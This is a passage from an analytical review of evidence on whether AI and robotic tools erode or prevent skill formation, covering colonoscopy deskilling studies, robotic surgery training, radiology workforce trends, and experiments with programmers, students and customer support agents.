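No study appears to have followed radiology residents through years of training with AI and then tested them without it. *AI as Teammate* (August 2026), which reviewed clinical training more broadly, concluded that there was still no direct evidence of never-skilling, in which trainees fail to develop a skill because they rely on AI. Both optimists and pessimists therefore rely on short experiments.

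### Libraries of confirmed cases

If AI reduces the number of scans trainees read, a department can choose some of their cases. Perceptual learning exercises like Kellman's would suit radiology well, but examples with the right answers are difficult to collect. SIIM (2025) describes a hospital system that matches radiology reports with later pathology reports and displays them side by side. Radiologists mark whether the two agree and flag interesting cases, which gradually builds a database of proven diagnoses.

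Such a database will have too few normal scans, because doctors do not biopsy people who look healthy. To include them, the database needs the kind of long follow-up that He and colleagues used for their harmless cases.

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, use AI to decide which cases each resident needs. A language model sorts the diseases a resident has seen on the job, and the resident then receives teaching cases to fill the gaps (McKee, 2024, *Using AI to Increase Residents' Exposure to Important Pathologies*). In results published in 2026, the AI identified gaps and suggested suitable cases with more than 90 percent accuracy, according to Imaging Technology News. Residents saw a wider range of disease without giving up any real patients. However, the published results measure only what residents saw, and seeing more diseases does not guarantee that residents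 will recognise them when reading scans at night.

An article from the American College of Radiology suggests building lessons from the AI's mistakes. Residents would review scans in which the AI had flagged bleeding in the brain, decide whether they agreed and explain why. This is close to the work of an exception handler, and hospitals that use AI already produce such scans. The lessons would leave out bleeding that the AI failed to flag unless someone also collected those cases.

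Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that automation bias can weaken people's ability to oversee an AI, and cited Dratsch's finding that it affects even the most experienced readers. According to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, it remains an open question for training programmes and certification bodies whether trainees across the specialty will lose skills, never acquire them or learn them wrongly.

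### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). Ten years have now passed, and US radiologists are still well paid, earning an average of $571,000 in 2025.

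Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that US residency positions rose by about 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. Practising radiologists increased by only 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, barely keeping up with the population. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* lists early retirements, growing numbers of scans and stagnant funding for residencies among the causes of the shortage. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' director of education said the country could not meet its shortfall without training significantly more people, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. strives to address huge workforce challenges* (2022).

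Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about radiologists' jobs. The five societies accept that AI can match human readers in many uses, and MASAI showed that it can replace a large share of second readings. But radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and consider the images alongside the patient's history. Demand for scans also kept growing.

Some radiologists still give the same advice. *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) describes a senior radiologist who argued against accepting new residents because AI would outperform them by the time they graduated. Most colleagues who replied laughed it off. The radiologist could still be right even though Hinton's deadline passed, because AI is much more capable than it was in 2016 and someone who starts residency now will finish around 2030. But a programme that closes too early takes years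 to recover. If US programmes had admitted nobody from 2017 onwards, six classes of more than 1,000 radiologists each would have been missing by 2026.

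## Colonoscopy: detection rates after doctors worked with AI

Researchers have better evidence for colonoscopy than for radiology on how doctors work without AI, because many clinics already count what each doctor finds. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The main target is the adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

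The adenoma detection rate matters because patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer afterwards. Each extra percentage point is associated with about 3 percent fewer interval cancers, which are those that appear between examinations, according to Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. The recommended minimum rate in screening is 25 percent in European guidelines and 35 percent in American ones. Doctors still miss about a quarter of all adenomas.

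The AI in these studies marks anything in the video that looks like a growth, but it can't mark growths in parts of the bowel the camera never passes. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the whole lining. If so, software that marks a few more tiny adenomas could raise the rate without protecting patients as much as the usual figures imply. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

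### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI was introduced, then compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

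Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4 percent. This fall of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

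If the usual link between detection rates and cancer held, a fall of six points would mean about a fifth more interval cancers. That estimate is probably too high, because the number of advanced adenomas (those that are large or look more dangerous under the microscope) found per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The missing adenomas may therefore have been mostly small, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

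The fall also varied between doctors and centres. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors, while the rate among the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that chance could explain. At the centre with the highest starting rate, it fell by 12 percentage points. Unusually high figures tend to drop back towards the average on their own, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

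### Why detection might fall

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who grow used to the alerts become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while the AI was on. This fits the idea that people search less actively when they expect a machine to point things out, but the experiment doesn't show whether the habit persists once the AI is off.

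van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the study, offer a kinder interpretation. Doctors may move their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. That is plausible, but better exposure should have helped them find more adenomas, and they found fewer.

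Neither explanation is quite skill decay. These doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop pointed to a genuine change in behaviour. A change in attention could develop within weeks and might disappear just as quickly.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how doctors perform with and without it. The Polish doctors already had plenty of unaided practice. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that practice was not enough to prevent it, so the checks may be the more useful recommendation.

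### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argued that the extra work might explain the result. Busier doctors may inspect the lining faster, and the study has no data on how long they took. However, the count leaves out the screening examinations that stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by much less.

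The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should raise it. Adjusting for both made almost no difference to the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. People from a waiting list may simply have had fewer adenomas.

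The study's results with the AI on give some support to this. The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of those 734 examinations, also below the 28.4 percent from before they had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain would have taken these doctors to around 34 percent. Either they had become less careful even with the AI's help, or something unrelated to AI had lowered the rate whether or not it was on.

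Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first possibility and conclude from it that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Trials usually compare examinations with and without AI by the same doctors over the same months. If working with AI makes those doctors worse when they work without it, the trials compare AI with an artificially weak alternative. This might help explain why randomised trials found a benefit from AI but many studies of everyday practice did not.

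How examinations were chosen to be done without AI is a smaller worry, because the choice depended on the date. But the researchers did not randomise the comparison between autumn and winter, and no centre went without AI over the same months to show whether detection rates would have changed anyway. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper controls.

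### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. These are the percentages:

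| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their detection rate was higher after it was removed, but mostly because the doctors who did most of the examinations in that last phase had found more polyps from the start. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer. Once the analysis accounted for this, neither group's rate had clearly risen or fallen.

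This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The study also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones. Pedersen and colleagues point to another difference. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether, so any effect may have worn off. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so this is not a quarrel between rival camps.)

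If the drop occurs only while doctors keep switching between working with and without AI, it should have appeared at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The same doctors worked in both kinds of room, 53 of them according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, analyzed 4,712 examinations there, matched so that patients in the two kinds of room were similar. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25 percent or more kept improving, and those who had started lower showed no significant change.

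Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss due to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

Henry and East also noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of examinations without AI but in only 0.7 percent with it, and suggested that the alerts might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across. Doctors would rarely miss a growth of that size with or without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had not captured. That explanation seems more likely, but it also weakens the study's other comparisons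 between the rooms.

Together, these studies make a large, lasting drop in experienced doctors' detection rates unlikely. A smaller drop is still possible while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and the Polish study is the main evidence for it.

### Doctors who learned with AI

All the doctors in the Polish study were very experienced, so it provides no direct evidence about never-skilling. The editorial on the Japanese study mistakenly says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors.

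Trials with trainees mostly measure how much AI helps them while it is on. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, four of them with doctors in training and one with qualified doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 7 percentage points but made no clear difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a Hong Kong trial in which the relative gain was largest among the most junior trainees. None of the five combined trials later tested the doctors without AI, so they can't show whether a large gain among beginners comes from learning or from relying on the AI.

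One study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared how six doctors at one centre in Krakow performed after training. Three had trained with AI and three without, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each doctor did afterwards, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which lie flat against the lining and are easy to overlook (12.5 against 7.1 percent).

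This result is the opposite of never-skilling. The trainees used the same software as the experienced doctors in the Polish study. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned from the alerts to look carefully. Even false alarms may have helped, because the trainee had to inspect the spot and decide whether anything was there. A supervisor was there to correct the trainee's answer.

The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors. The doctors were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training, they had different mentors, and the study has no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. Earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite found detection rates from 14 to 36 percent among trainees. With that much variation between individuals, two groups of three could easily differ by five points for reasons unrelated to AI.

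The results from the seven less experienced doctors in Norway add little evidence. These doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basics without AI. They were also still gaining experience, and the last phase came well over a year after the first. A steady detection rate over that time could mean that AI did no harm, or that it cancelled out an improvement they would otherwise have made.

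### Two trials that could settle it

To study experienced doctors, researchers could randomly assign clinics to get AI either now or a year later. Each month that year, both groups would do some examinations without AI, on randomly chosen patients. A screening programme that stopped in January would then affect both groups alike. After the year, the first group would stop using AI for several months to show whether any loss was temporary.

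To detect a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 22 percent with the usual 80 percent power, the trial would need about 800 unaided examinations in each group if all doctors were equally skilled. Because their skill varies, it would need more, spread over dozens of doctors. It should record how long each inspection took and the size of each growth, and a second doctor should re-examine some of the patients to count the growths the first doctor missed. Withholding AI from some patients would be easier to defend here than in many fields, because unaided colonoscopy is still routine care and nobody has shown that AI prevents cancers.

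Studying never-skilling requires a separate trial that randomly assigns beginners, before their first colonoscopy, to train with or without AI. A third group could inspect each stretch of bowel unaided, then again with the AI on, so that they make their own judgement first. All of them would then do several hundred examinations without AI. They should also watch recordings, with the AI's markings on the screen, in which the AI missed a growth that someone later found. The unaided examinations would test whether doctors can replace the AI, and the recordings whether they can catch its mistakes, which is the more common task for an exception handler.

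The number of trainees matters more than the number of patients in designing a trial. If trainees' detection rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, which roughly fits the range in the earlier research, a trial would need about 23 trainees in each group to reliably detect a five-point difference. The Krakow study had three. Few hospitals train that many endoscopists at once, so several would have to take part and agree to have some trainees do their first 500 examinations without AI.

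## Robotic surgery: when the surgeon no longer needs the trainee

A trainee learning colonoscopy holds the camera whether or not the AI is on. But surgical trainees lost most of their practice when hospitals began buying robots in the 2000s, because the machines left them with little to do. The best-known robot, the da Vinci system made by the US company Intuitive Surgical, is not AI and makes no decisions, so the surgeon's judgement is as necessary as before. The surgeon controls its four mechanical arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. Hospitals adopted these robots long enough ago for researchers to check whether training has recovered.

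### From four hands to two

In open surgery, the attending surgeon can't do most of the work without a resident's hands in the patient as well, the management researcher Matt Beane explains in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). Residents therefore get practice by helping, and move from easier steps to harder ones. In robotic surgery, one surgeon at a console can do nearly everything. The resident either stands beside the patient sucking out smoke and fluid, or sits at a second console and waits for a turn.

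Letting the resident operate becomes a favour, and it makes the operation longer. In *Beyond safety* (Robohub, 2015), an early report from the fieldwork, Beane describes an expert removing possibly cancerous lymph nodes in 10 minutes. On another day, a resident struggled for 40 minutes to do the same.

Beane's full study, *Shadow Learning* (2018), compares open and robotic surgery at five hospitals over two years and includes interviews with surgeons and residents at 13 other leading US teaching hospitals. He observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), a reprint of one of his articles. At his sites, residents generally spent a tenth to a twentieth as much time operating in robotic surgery as in open surgery. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) describes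 a senior resident who leads much of an open prostate operation. Six months later, the resident will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic one.

The practice residents did get was also worse. In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane (2018) describes attendings who constantly corrected residents in front of the whole team and kept taking back the controls. A resident who makes a mistake in open surgery usually keeps working, but one who loses the console can only sit and think about what went wrong.

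Only a minority of residents became competent with the robot, though all of them could legally operate with it once they finished training. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, which draws on a *Wired* interview, puts the competent share at about one in five at top institutions. The figure is rough because Beane based his judgement on observations and interviews. He was looking for best practice, so he mostly watched urology, the specialty with the most robotic experience. His sites were therefore probably not unusually bad.

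### How the successful few learned

The residents who succeeded did so by departing from the norms of surgical training, mostly out of sight. Beane calls this shadow learning. Nobody punished them for it or discussed it openly.

Some trainees specialised early, looking for mentors and research projects that would get them near a robot, often while still in medical school, and neglecting other subjects. Many also rehearsed alone. One resident watched a one-hour video of the same procedure about 200 times. Others practised on simulators, which taught them enough basic control to impress an attending, who might then let them do more of a real operation. But the simulator software often ran only on the hospital's own console, so they had to stay into the evening to practise, when the operating room was empty. Public videos tended to show operations in which nothing went wrong, and some senior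 surgeons thought the simulators also included too few errors.

Residents learned to recover from errors by operating with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some worked under star surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated to departments with less robotic experience, where the attendings trusted residents from an elite hospital and were less able to notice poor technique.

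Patients in those operations risked an inexperienced surgeon making a mistake with no expert watching closely. Other residents lost out too, because attendings gave more console time to those who could already operate well. The early specialists were mostly heading for jobs that required general skills, and Beane's data suggest they would be badly prepared for an important exception in robotic surgery, when a surgeon nicks a vein and the team may have to quickly detach the robot, cut the patient open and repair the damage by hand.

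Beane's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, suggests that such rule-bending matters most in the first ten to twenty years of a major change in surgical technique. If so, residents should need it less by now.

### What the consoles recorded

The robot records who controls its arms, so later researchers could measure residents' operating time directly. *Behind the pattern* (Wang, Woelfel and colleagues, 2024) used records of 420 gallbladder and hernia operations at Ohio State University. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 lung operations there. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) drew on residents' reports, including the time recorded by the robot, on 66 operations of various kinds at a community programme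 in Cincinnati. All these operations used two consoles. The table gives the percentage of operating time trainees spent at the controls, as an average for Ohio State and a median range for Cincinnati.

| Operations | Junior trainees | Senior trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder and hernia, Ohio State, 2019–21 | 27 | 42 |
| Lung, Ohio State, 2022–23 | 2 | 23 |
| Various, Cincinnati, 2022 | 0–25 | 51–75 |

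Fifteen minutes in four hours is about 6 percent, so senior residents now seem to get much more practice, at least in common operations. The figures may somewhat overstate that practice, because Wang and colleagues left out operations in which no resident used the console, and the Cincinnati residents did not have to report every operation. None of the three studies compared robotic with open surgery at the same hospital, so they cannot show how much of Beane's original gap has closed.

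The results for lung operations are less encouraging. Senior trainees, in their sixth or seventh year after medical school, did more than half of the operating in only 6 of 42 cases. Half of these trainees were acute care surgeons on an elective rotation, which probably lowered the average, but Guo and colleagues still found the result concerning.

### Why some attendings hand over the controls

A second console lets an attending hand over the controls and take them back without moving around the operating table. At the sites Beane studied, the second console did not noticeably increase residents' operating time. Later results are better, but Rahul, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found only 12 dual-console studies that met the criteria for their review, *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*. In one of these studies, on hysterectomies, the second console gave fellows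 about 26 more minutes at the controls without more complications.

Bagrodia, Alvarez and colleagues analysed 43,507 US lung operations from 2021 and 2022 in *Teaching landscape of robotic anatomic lung resection* (2025). A second console was active in 43 percent of the operations, and 36 percent of the surgeons never used one, though some may not have had access to one. Even when the second console is active, the trainee may not operate, as the junior trainees at Ohio State found.

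The attendings Wang and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about how experienced the resident was and how much time they had. One added an hour and a half to two hours to every booking to leave time for teaching, and so did perhaps three operations a day instead of four. Several who made teaching a priority were on a salary. Attendings paid by how much work they did said teaching could cost them income. One described a division that scheduled six operations a day and gave them to fellows because residents would be too slow.

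Attendings with less than ten years' experience gave senior residents 57 percent of the console time, while more experienced ones gave them 34 percent. The number of robotic operations an attending had done made no difference. Bagrodia and colleagues also found that surgeons newer to the robot used the second console more, and suggested that they may teach as they were taught. If so, training could improve further as older surgeons retire, but the younger ones may also give residents less console time once their pay depends on output.

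Teaching may add less time than attendings fear. Lung operations with a second console took a median of 18 minutes more console time, and harder cases at teaching hospitals may explain some of that. Guo and colleagues found no significant link between a trainee's share of the operating and the length or cost of the operation, though blood loss was slightly higher when trainees did more. Trainees did so little in most cases that a link could easily have gone undetected.

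### Curricula and case counts

Many programmes now require residents to qualify before they use the console on a patient. *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery* describes one where residents must complete two online modules, score at least 90 percent on a simulator and assist at the bedside in five operations. Stanford Medicine's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) announced a course with its own requirements, partly to make attendings confident about entrusting more of their operations to residents.

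This kind of preparation makes a resident safer to teach, but it doesn't oblige the attending to hand over the controls. Ohio State's lung trainees had to earn a certificate, pass 13 simulator modules and assist in ten operations, yet the juniors still did almost none of the operating. Programmes also seem to track training at the console less carefully than the preparation for it. *A systematic review of robotic colorectal surgery programs worldwide* examined six programmes that all included console training and found that none stated any measures of performance for it.

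Minimum case numbers put more pressure on a programme, because residents cannot graduate without meeting them. US general surgery residents need 850 major operations, according to Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025). These include 100 basic and 75 complex laparoscopic operations, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with hand-held instruments, but there is no robotic category. Urology, by contrast, requires 80 robotic cases. A minimum for robotic surgery would be more useful if it also specified how much of each operation the resident must do. The consoles already record this, and newer models can report it after every case.

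More time at the console can also mean less practice at operating by hand. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review of robotic gallbladder surgery, notes a concern that residents will learn fewer laparoscopic skills as robotic training expands, and that they see fewer operations converted to open surgery. The Trinity Health Michigan residents averaged six operations in which they opened the chest, one more than the minimum. Surgeons who specialise in the lungs train for longer, but they too increasingly learn on robots. Like pilots who no longer navigate by beacon, surgeons come to need the older skill only in emergencies and rarely practise it.

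### Whether new surgeons can operate alone

Researchers have measured residents' time at the console much better than how well they operate when they graduate. Most of the evidence on their ability is about confidence. Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 56 percent of new heart and lung surgeons lacked confidence in robotic lung surgery or wanted more instruction. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* cites a study in which 64 percent of final-year urology residents said they could not remove part of a kidney with the robot on their own. That operation is hard, but 61 percent also lacked confidence in robotic prostate removal, an established use of the robot.

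Attendings' ratings are a more direct measure, though not of robotic skill specifically. *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, a national analysis of final-year residents in stomach, oesophageal and weight-loss surgery, found that fewer than half of the ratings showed both meaningful autonomy and competence. About a third of the variation in autonomy was associated with the training programme, which suggests that a programme's choices matter a great deal, although programmes also differ in their residents and patients.

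The robot is only one reason residents operate less on their own. Guo and colleagues cite records from US veterans' hospitals in which residents were the main surgeon in 3.7 percent of chest operations in 2004 and 0.5 percent in 2019. The share was already tiny in 2004, so something besides the robot must have kept it low. Limits on residents' working hours had also reduced the number of operations they could join.

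Training has therefore partly recovered, mainly in common operations and where attendings have time and incentive to teach. The second console helped by making it easy for attendings to take back control. But hospitals still have to pay for practice that open surgery provided as part of the work, and the evidence doesn't show that most graduates can safely perform robotic surgery on their own.

### The same mechanism outside surgery

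The robot reduced training because surgeons no longer needed a trainee's help, although they still relied on their own judgement. An employer could reduce training in the same way with AI that is far from able to replace its senior staff. If senior staff can use the AI to do the work that juniors used to do, they no longer need juniors working alongside them.

In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank that used algorithms to help value companies. Junior analysts collected raw reports and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted the valuations without the juniors. This reduced the risk of junior mistakes and saved the partners from explaining their work. In one group, juniors and partners ignored the new practice and kept analysing the valuations together. They were slower and made mistakes that were hard to catch,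 but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave values billions of dollars apart for the same company. This is a single case, but it suggests that juniors who take part in difficult work can help catch a machine's errors while they learn.

Surgery could go through a similar change again. Many experienced robotic surgeons told Beane they expected machines to take over the routine parts of operations, which could let one surgeon run several operations at once. Attendings are most willing to give residents these routine parts. In Ohio State's lung operations, senior trainees did 42 percent of the work of cutting a ligament below the lung, one of the simpler steps, and 14 percent of the work of freeing the pulmonary artery, where a mistake is much more dangerous.

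## Programmers, support agents and students: whether working with AI teaches or prevents learning

Junior programmers, too, have traditionally started with the routine parts of the job. They learn how a large program fits together by fixing simple bugs and adding small features. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own, can now do much of this work. Unlike a surgical robot, which cannot explain an operation to a resident, these agents can usually explain the programs they write. Working with AI might therefore teach beginners more than the old routine did. It might also let them finish the work without learning much, and experiments have found both outcomes.

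### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. The other half had only the instructions and web search. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while the rest of the program keeps running. Everyone worked as fast as they could, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

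The programmers with AI scored 50 percent on average and those without it 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in this result. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant, and the difference could be due to chance. But four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

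The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find out why code was wrong. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The gap may have been widest there because people without AI got more practice at debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one. Several of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz later covered. Debugging is also the skill that people need most when they handle the hard cases in AI-written code.

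Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
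| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI and were slightly faster. They ran into many errors but fixed them without help. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and did not noticeably improve the quiz score, so thinking about the code probably mattered more than spending time on it. These groups are tiny, though. People also chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

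Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows how fairly skilled people learn something new, which is not quite never-skilling. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, but only four people had three years of experience or less, too few to show whether using AI sets beginners back more.

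Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite a warning. They had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. An employer who asks juniors to do some work unaided may have the same problem.

### Answers and hints in school mathematics

The programmers all had the same assistant but used it differently. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) instead varied the assistant. They randomly divided nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, then among the best models. Another had a version that gave hints instead of answers and included guidance from teachers. The third had only their textbook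 and notes.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot got grades 48 percent higher than those with the textbook, and students with the hints got grades 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group's grades were 17 percent lower than the textbook group's. This is a relative difference, unlike the 17 percentage points between the two groups of programmers. The students with the hints did about as well on the exam as the textbook group, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

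The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the huge improvement during practice did not lead to better exam results. A school looking only at practice grades would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

PsyPost reports that the chatbot sometimes gave wrong answers and that students copied them without understanding the material. Today's models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics. That would keep students from learning wrong methods, but it would also give them less reason to check an answer before copying it.

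### Support agents when the AI failed

The best evidence that people can learn from an AI while working comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large US software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American businesses with problems such as payroll taxes or a broken login. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

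Mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. Its developers had trained an early GPT model on past conversations, marking which ones came from top performers. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38 percent of them.

Support agents with the AI solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30 percent, while those with more than a year in the job became no more productive overall and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had the AI from the start performed as well after two months as others did after more than six. This could mean they learned the job faster, but they might only have been copying the AI's suggestions.

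To test whether support agents were learning from the AI or only copying it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the AI stopped giving suggestions for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. Agents who had only been copying should have gone back to their old speed. Those who had used the AI for a month did, roughly. Those who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than before they had AI, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning.

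This is almost the opposite of what happened to the programmers, who learned least when they relied most on the AI. But the outage evidence is weaker than the company's productivity figures. It covers only the length of chats, so agents may have been quicker without solving more problems. Outages were also rare, and the estimates are noisy. The estimates suggest chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages and 10 to 15 percent shorter when the AI was working. Learning alone cannot easily explain why agents would save more time without the AI than with it, so the chats during outages probably differed in some way.

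The agents also got regular practice without the AI. Even on normal days, it made no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats, including unusual ones, partly because it had too little data about some situations. A more capable system would make suggestions in more of these chats, and today's systems can handle many of them without an agent.

The effect on the best agents matters for the supply of experts. They increasingly followed the AI's suggestions, though these slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest the agents may have stopped trying to write something better when an adequate reply was ready to use. The AI had learned from these agents, so if they stopped writing better replies, future versions would have fewer good answers to new problems to learn from.

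### AI tutors

AI tutors designed mainly to teach, which none of these programmers or support agents had, have done well in trials. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Over two weeks, students alternated between learning on their own with an AI tutor and attending a good class, where they worked on problems together and the teacher gave feedback before explaining anything. They still learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time.

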